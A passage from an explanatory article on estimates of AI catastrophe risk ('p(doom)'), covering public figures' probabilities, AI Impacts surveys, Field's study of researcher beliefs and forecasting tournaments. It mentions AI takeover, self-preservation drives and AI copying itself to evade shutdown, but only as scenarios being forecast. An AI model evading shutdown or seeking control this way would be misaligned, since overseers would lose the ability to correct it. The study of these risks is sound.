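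(0.4 × 2) / (0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1) ≈ 57%,

and the total goes from 5.1% to 7.3%. An optimist who thinks careless training would have produced these incidents either way shouldn't change the figure at all.

The same incidents might also make a catastrophe less likely by prompting people to act. Soares expects civilisation to waste every such warning. He points out that even a pandemic costing about $10 trillion didn't lead governments to stop risky research on viruses. Carlsmith cites the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which changed policy a great deal despite doing far less damage. After an incident, someone could therefore raise their probability of misalignment but lower their probability that misalignment leads to catastrophe.

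### One person, several probabilities

Paul Christiano's published guesses show how much depends on the outcome someone has in mind. In April 2023 he gave three main figures, where "powerful AI" means AI that makes human labour obsolete:

- AI takeover: 22%. This combines 15% for AI that people build and 7% for still smarter AI that those systems later build.
- Most people dying within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9%.
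- Humanity irreversibly damaging its future within those ten years: 46%. This combines the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

By "most" Christiano meant more than half, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction. He also thought most people would survive in about half of the takeovers.

Around the same time, a widely read list put Christiano at 10–20%, while Futurism quoted him on "a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after human-level AI. The lower range is close to his figures for takeover and mass death, and 50% is close to his figure for a badly damaged future. A reader who didn't know he had separate figures for these outcomes could easily have concluded that he had changed his mind or contradicted himself.

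He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Only his 15% estimate, for a takeover by AI that people build, had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The estimate accounts for people's efforts to prevent a takeover. Without those efforts, he would raise it to 50%.

A researcher who replied with his own guesses assigned 24% to AI takeover, 36% to things turning out fine, and 33% to futures that didn't fit any of his categories. Neither Carlsmith's product nor Cohen's sum includes a term for such futures.

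### What public figures have said

Most public estimates come without a calculation, and many without a deadline. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives the figures for Musk and Hubinger below, and Hinton's range. In the table, "none" means the person gave no deadline.

| Person | Date | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 2024 | 99.9% or more | Human extinction | 100 years |
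| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Undated | Over 95% | AI catastrophe, in which he expects everyone to die | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | October 2026 | 50% | Doom, if people create superintelligence | None |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Yoshua Bengio | July 2023 | 20% | Catastrophe | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | June 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | None |
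| Elon Musk | Undated | As high as 20% | AI catastrophe | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction | 10 years |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | October 2026 | 5–50% | Any self-inflicted doom in which AI helps cause it | None |
| Yann LeCun | April 2024 | Under 0.01% | Human extinction | None |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | No number | A risk "big enough to take seriously" | None |

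Hinton's independent impression is that the risk is above 50%, but he lowers his estimate to 10–20% because other well-informed people are less worried. This adjustment is sensible, though it means the published figures aren't fully independent of one another. If everyone adjusted towards everyone else, the estimates would converge without anyone learning anything new about AI.

Bengio explained part of the reasoning behind his 20% estimate. He gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level abilities within a decade, and a chance above 50% that it would then turn against humanity on a large scale, either by itself or because people directed it to. Multiplying these gives more than 25%, so his 20% must also reflect some chance that humanity would avoid the worst outcome.

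Aaronson's range depends on what counts as doom. The 2023 list that gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20% gave Aaronson's as 2%. His newer range covers every way people might destroy themselves with AI's help, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much more worried he has become.

An estimate's deadline can matter as much as its definition. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 10% over ten years would add up to about 65% over a century. Hubinger doesn't have to believe that, since most of the risk may fall in the few years when superintelligence first arrives. But his figure is a stronger claim about the near future than 10% with no deadline.

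Among the sceptics, LeCun thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity, and the investor Marc Andreessen has put the probability at zero. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a number because they don't think anyone has a sound basis for one. A table like this leaves out people who decline or lists them without a figure, so it can make the experts look more worried than they are.

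### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Hubinger stated his figure during a public argument that introduced p(doom) to millions of people. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

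Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. His ten years run to 2036, well beyond Coxon's "end of the decade", and Coxon gave no probability, so the two men agreed that the danger is serious but not necessarily on its size or timing.

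Both were talking about future AI. Hubinger called the risk from present models low. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN there was currently no risk of extinction, because today's models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. He expected the danger to come from systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

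Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In its August risk assessment, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, the company had rated the risk that AI doing research by itself would lead to a catastrophe as low, though it was less confident of this than before and saw "early signs of potential acceleration". The low rating is compatible with Hubinger's figure, because the assessment covers Anthropic's existing models, while Hubinger was worried about models that nobody has built.

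The day after Coxon resigned, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and its safety committee. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He also said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. His warning can't be compared directly with the 22% chance of takeover he gave in 2023, because the warning assumes that alignment doesn't become more robust, while the earlier estimate allowed for the chance that people would solve the problem.

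### Do developers gain from alarming claims?

Many people took Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Axios noted that Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public in an offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC she was shocked, but suggested that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Critics of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement had likewise argued that companies gain when their products sound powerful.

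Coxon denied in his post that the fear was a marketing stunt, and said that executives and senior researchers choose calmer words for the press than they use in private. Samuel Marks, who works on the supervision of advanced AI at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior employees there are generally more concerned. Outsiders can't easily check these insiders' claims. Not every senior figure fits the pattern, as Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, put the risk at 0–10% in 2025.

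Announcing that the company has no plan for controlling its future product would also be strange marketing, since it strengthens the case of politicians such as Bernie Sanders, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence. Nor can self-interest explain why Turing, Wiener and Good raised the worry long before the companies existed. Hinton and Bengio, who don't work for AI developers, give estimates close to Amodei's.

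Financial interests can also lower estimates. A company about to sell shares has reason to make its technology sound powerful, but also reason not to tell investors that it might kill people. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave his figure of under 0.01%, and Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies. Some readers of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* thought he had softened his language because he was becoming a director.

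A more serious problem is that people who fear AI are more likely to join a safety team, spend months on a calculation and publish the result, while someone who finds the idea silly will usually work on something else. The published estimates will therefore lean towards alarm even if everyone is sincere. Carlsmith acknowledged that the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were also "heavily selected for being concerned", and he expected this to distort his judgement in ways he couldn't fully correct.

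## What surveys of AI researchers show

Surveys can reach AI researchers who would never publish a p(doom), including those who find the subject silly. Katja Grace's group AI Impacts runs the longest-running series and has surveyed AI researchers four times. In the newest results, about half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

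### The four AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts emails its surveys to researchers who have published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys covered two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the last two covered six venues. Most recipients work on AI but not on its long-term risks.

| Survey taken | Venues | Response rate | Respondents | Median chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
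| 2016 | 2 | 21% | 352 | 5% |
| 2022 | 2 | 17% | 738 | 5% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 15% | 2,778 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 10% | 1,580 | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a different question than the others. Respondents gave probabilities for five possible long-run effects on humanity of *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers of 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". These add up to only 80% because each median was calculated separately. Many respondents also doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion, which goes back to I. J. Good, and only 29% gave it more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct.

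From 2022, the surveys also included direct questions about extinction. One was about how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or similar disempowerment, and the median answer in 2022 was 5%. Another version was about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%.

AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed people it had invited by mistake. The general question now had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. These figures are the newest in the series, but they were 21 months old on publication, so respondents answered before the attack on Hugging Face and the public resignations of 2026.

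In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the 2024 survey, 34% said faster AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% said slower development would. Support for more safety research was much broader, at 72%.

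### What the extinction question includes

The surveyed probability includes futures in which everyone survives but permanently loses control, as well as those in which everyone dies. A respondent who answers 10% and thinks people would survive half of these catastrophes puts the probability of extinction at 5%. The general question also doesn't require the AI to be misaligned, so respondents could include a war fought with AI-designed weapons.

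People often leave out the second half of the question's wording. In November 2026, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that "this technology kills us all if we keep building it". The survey's median of 10% was for a broader outcome than extinction, and the general question didn't ask respondents to assume that development continues.

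In 2023 each respondent answered one of three versions of the question, so the effects of the wording can be compared. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results below.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Humans' inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
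| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version got higher answers than the first, even though it should have got lower ones, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Similarly, people sometimes judge a plane crash caused by terrorism to be more likely than a plane crash of any kind, because naming the cause makes the event easier to imagine. Different people answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the 2022 medians differed in the same direction.

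The 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points and didn't change the median. Either most respondents expected any catastrophe to happen within a century, or they paid little attention to the limit.

Wording made a much larger difference to the dates researchers gave. In 2023 they gave machines a 50% chance of being able to outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the full automation of every occupation a 50% chance only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the gap was still 56 years in the next survey (2042 and 2098) and couldn't fully explain it. Some respondents may have thought that people would keep certain jobs for humans. But if one change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, a difference of a few percentage points between two extinction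 questions shouldn't carry much weight.

Other surveys use the word "catastrophic" for far smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts answered questions over three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business continued as usual. Such outcomes included a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina also caused more than $100 billion in losses, so these results can't support a claim about human extinction.

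### Why the mean is three times the median

A few high answers can raise the mean a long way without affecting the median. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities:

0%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 30%, 80%

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which are both 5%. The answers add up to 150, so the mean is 15%. The last two answers account for 110 of that 150. If the most worried person had answered 20% instead of 80%, the mean would be 9% and the median would still be 5%.

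The median would stay the same if the two people who gave more than 15% had both answered 99%, so it doesn't show how worried they are. The mean does change with their answers, but it doesn't show that only two of the ten are that worried. Someone betting on the outcome who considered all ten equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives each person's probability equal weight. The median is safer if some of the extreme answers are careless. IFLScience mistakenly reported the 2023 survey's median of 5% as a "mean prediction".

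In the 2024 survey, the mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%. Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If those who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 12%, then those who gave at least 25% would have averaged about 53%. The 3% and 12% are guesses, but they show how the mean can be 18% when about half the respondents gave less than 10%.

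The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them give 10% or more, and then jumps. In 2023, between 41% and 50% of those who answered the general question had already given at least 10%, so a shift by fewer than one respondent in ten was enough to double the median.

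Neither average shows the spread of answers, which ran from 0% to 100% in 2023. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general question to 241 language models from 33 developers and found that more reasoning barely changed their estimates. The models' agreement with the latest human median isn't independent confirmation, because they learn from human writing, which probably includes reports of these surveys.

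### The people who didn't reply

Only one researcher in ten replied to the fourth survey, and the rest could in principle hold very different views. If none of them would have given 10% or more, the true share would be about 5% instead of 51%. That is very unlikely, but the results still depend on an assumption about the researchers who didn't reply.

Paul Christiano worked through a milder case when a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* criticised the 2023 response rate. About 40% of respondents had given at least 10%. Suppose worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest. If p is the true share of worried researchers, then

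3p / (3p + (1 − p)) = 0.4,

which gives a p of about 18%. Christiano rounded this to 20%. With the 51% from the next survey, the same assumption gives 26%, and the true median would be below 10%. Christiano thought a threefold difference implausibly large, because the invitation presented the survey as being about "progress in AI" and so gave worried people no obvious reason to reply more often.

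Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring, but they could only compare characteristics known for everyone on the list, and the opinions about AI of those who didn't reply are unknown. The later fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% also makes it harder to tell whether researchers' opinions have changed or different kinds of researchers are replying.

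Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find people to invite. The survey therefore misses many of the people who know most about the newest systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about it, which is the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect. It adds that even experts have no track record of predicting AI at this level, so nobody can check how reliable their predictions are.

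Newspapers and companies have since run smaller surveys that are even harder to interpret. Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%, some others considered it low, and a third group, which a median would leave out, thought too little was known to give a number.

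People can consistently give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about something they consider nearly certain, so a probability doesn't show how much somebody thinks about the danger. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

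### AI as a tool or as an agent

Surveys that ask researchers for probabilities show that they disagree but not why. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind their estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he emailed had published at NeurIPS. He also contacted about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from the fellowship that funded his work.

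Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements that Field drew from interviews with AI researchers. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. These disagreements bear on the second and fourth steps of the argument that humans would lose.

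The clusters are tendencies rather than separate camps. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since someone can think that a danger deserves research and that Yudkowsky exaggerates it.

Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety.

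| Concept | Knew it fairly well or well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (giving AI the goals people would have if they were wiser and better informed) | 8% | 77% |

According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% knew it at least fairly well, and at least 37% had done more than hear of it. Such low familiarity is still striking, because instrumental convergence is one of the main reasons to expect a misaligned AI to resist being switched off.

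Researchers can know the idea without knowing its name, however. About half of Field's respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, more than twice as many as knew the technical term well. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described AI safety to researchers in broader terms, such as making systems more robust and trustworthy. Its respondents reported moderate familiarity with the field on average, and 68% wanted it to have a higher priority.

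### Does knowledge create worry?

Field found that people who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. He concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The link is weak for most of the beliefs he measured. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers.

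Worry about AI could also lead people to learn the concepts. A student frightened by an essay about superintelligence may go on to learn what instrumental convergence means, while one who finds the essay absurd has no reason to read another. A third factor may also cause both. People who work in AI safety need to know its vocabulary, and most of them took the job because they were already worried.

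Field's sample includes some safety researchers, and even a few could have a large effect. His percentages for respondents' careers fit 86 answers, not 111, which would mean eight people were safety researchers. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought people could always turn AI off. If all eight safety researchers were in this group and disagreed with the statement, as their average answer suggests, then about four of the other 18 agreed, or 22%. That is still below 41%, but the gap is about a quarter smaller, and the numbers are so small that two or three people could change the result.

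The most concerned respondents in Field's survey were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts. A sceptic could attribute their worry to ignorance of machine learning, just as others attribute scepticism to ignorance of AI safety. Neither correlation shows whether learning more would change respondents' views.

Field's survey included an experiment to test whether reading warnings about AI changed respondents' level of concern. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, used for comparison, was a WIRED article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance.

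If ignorance were the main source of scepticism, a good explanation should have had more effect. But the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued far enough to be counted, about 22 per text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Field takes the result as a sign that both groups have stable worldviews, which fits poorly with his suggestion that many sceptics haven't come across the arguments.

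### A lecture audience at Harvard

An audience at Harvard changed its answers after hearing the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then discussed objections for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event.

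The question was AI Impacts' general one, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares calculated averages from the midpoints. Before anyone had spoken, the mean was 50.5%, about three times the figure for AI researchers in 2023.

The added instruction may have raised the answers, as may the great advances in AI since 2023. But the audience had also chosen to attend an event about human extinction. Before it began, 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk, compared with only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

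Self-selection can greatly distort a survey's results even if everyone answers honestly. In a hypothetical town where 900 people put the risk at 5% and 100 put it at 80%, the mean is 12.5%. If one in a hundred of the first group and one in five of the second come to a lecture on the subject, the audience has 9 people from the first group and 20 from the second, and its mean is about 57%. The AI Impacts surveys are less exposed to this problem because they start from a list of publications and aren't advertised as being about extinction. They are still partly exposed because people choose whether to reply.

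After the event, the Harvard audience's mean answer rose to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers the most. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
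| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is some evidence that hearing the argument can create worry, at least for an hour. However, the study had no comparison group, and a talk by LeCun might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction. People who had just listened to Soares may also have felt pressure to agree with him, even though they answered anonymously, and Soares helped write the study. About 40 people answered only the first survey, so nobody knows whether the talk persuaded them.

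Before the event, attendees who knew the arguments well gave estimates no higher than those who knew little. Field found that familiarity and concern go together, but self-selection may explain why the results differ. People who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it have no reason to attend such a lecture, so the newcomers who do come are likely to be unusually worried. This could hide a link between knowledge and worry in the wider population.

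## What forecasters estimate, and whether such numbers can be trusted

Unlike most AI researchers, superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions that others have checked. But those predictions were usually about world events a year or two ahead, and most superforecasters don't specialise in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters.

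### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the two groups to reach agreement by combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill.

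They didn't agree. The table gives the median answers. Its figures for all causes come from the institute's summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe here means that at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
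| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The first two rows show AI experts' answers, and the last two show answers from experts in all the fields. Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every danger, including nuclear war and disease, so part of the gap may only reflect who chooses to study dangers, although the gap was widest for AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suggest that people look harder for evidence that supports their own opinion when there is little risk of the results embarrassing them. A forecast about 2100 carries almost no such risk, unlike one about next year's election, and nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction.

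Readers of the results offered a simpler explanation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other topics wasn't long enough to absorb them. Others said that discussion had declined over time, or that the tournament lacked people who could make a good case for worrying. The institute designed a second study to test whether they were right.

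### Eight weeks on one question

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly, in April and May 2023. They chose eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and general researchers with a good knowledge of AI, whom the institute expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some members of this concerned group.

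The institute picked people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't measure how divided opinion is in general. It wanted to know whether the gap would shrink. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

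The study's definition of "existential catastrophe" was narrower than usual. It covered only extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stays below a million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so it excluded a future in which AI rules over billions of comfortable humans.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

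Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other's view largely matched what the other group wrote. Sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed in the same way about how to lay out the calculation.

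The two groups also started from different observations. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants noted that large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived. Both observations are accurate, but neither group could show that its own was the right one to apply to AI.

### Looking for a question that would settle it

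The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's estimates for 2100. They and the institute came up with about 250 ideas, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising ones. A good crux has to be informative and also have a real chance of going either way. If C is the event in question and D is the catastrophe, a consistent person's estimate today must satisfy

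P(D) = P(C) × P(D | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(D | not C).

Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to about 15.7%. The weighted average of 28% and 15.7% is the 20% she started with.

Under this rule, someone with a very low estimate can't consistently think they are likely to raise it many times over. A sceptic at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of later moving to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

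The next table gives median answers for some of the events. Before the forecasters considered any of these events, the median estimates of catastrophe were 25% and 0.10%.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
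| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reaches 5% | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Most people who have studied alignment carefully accept a theoretical solution | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |

For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If alignment researchers became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view wouldn't change at all. This may be reasonable, since people whose judgement you trust would presumably have a good reason to change their minds. It also means each side would dismiss much of the evidence the other finds most persuasive.

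Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. In both groups, the median person's estimate did not depend on whether AI pushes American economic growth above 4% a year or whether the government requires testing before release.

The question that did most to narrow the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. The institute illustrates the effect with two participants it calls Yael and Blake. Yael put the risk at 22.9% and Blake put it at 0.20%.

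| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 |
| If testers find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.20% | 19.2 |

Yael thought there was a 31.5% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Blake thought there was a 15% chance. The institute blended these into 22%. The expected gap in 2030 is then

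0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than today. The institute's own measure, which uses a logarithmic scale, likewise says that the answer would remove about 5% of their disagreement. If AI did turn out to have these abilities, Yael and Blake would be further apart than before. They would come closer only if nothing happened and Yael relaxed a little.

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't settle this question, which depends on all three abilities. Much worse events wouldn't have convinced the sceptics either. If AI systems killed large numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 1.3%. That is thirteen times the original estimate, but still far below the concerned group's estimate before any such deaths.

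The institute didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, so the combined effect of the cruxes could be larger than 5%. Still, most of the disagreement seems likely to remain in 2030, whatever happens before then.

### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10, if AI or its misuse caused them. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one of these would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) took as its main lesson from the study that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually.

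The comparison changes two things at once, the deadline and what counts as a disaster. Separating them shows where the agreement comes from.

| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent collapse | 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years | 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any disaster on the wider list | 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
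| Any disaster on the wider list | 3023 | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Most of the gap closes when the question covers terrible harm as well as extinction, even if the deadline stays at the end of this century. The sceptics were fairly worried about AI doing such harm, but they thought it extremely unlikely to leave almost nobody alive. Several of them stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, and RAND's researchers found the same. The agreement about the next thousand years is therefore mostly that AI could make life much worse, and it lends little support to a high probability of extinction.

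The rest of the disagreement is about timing. The concerned group put nearly all its risk before 2100, with 3% for the following century and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% for those later periods. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant thinking tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450 and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

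The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. A few important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars. Robots might lag far behind software, or people might decide not to use the most powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave this last possibility a 20% chance, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

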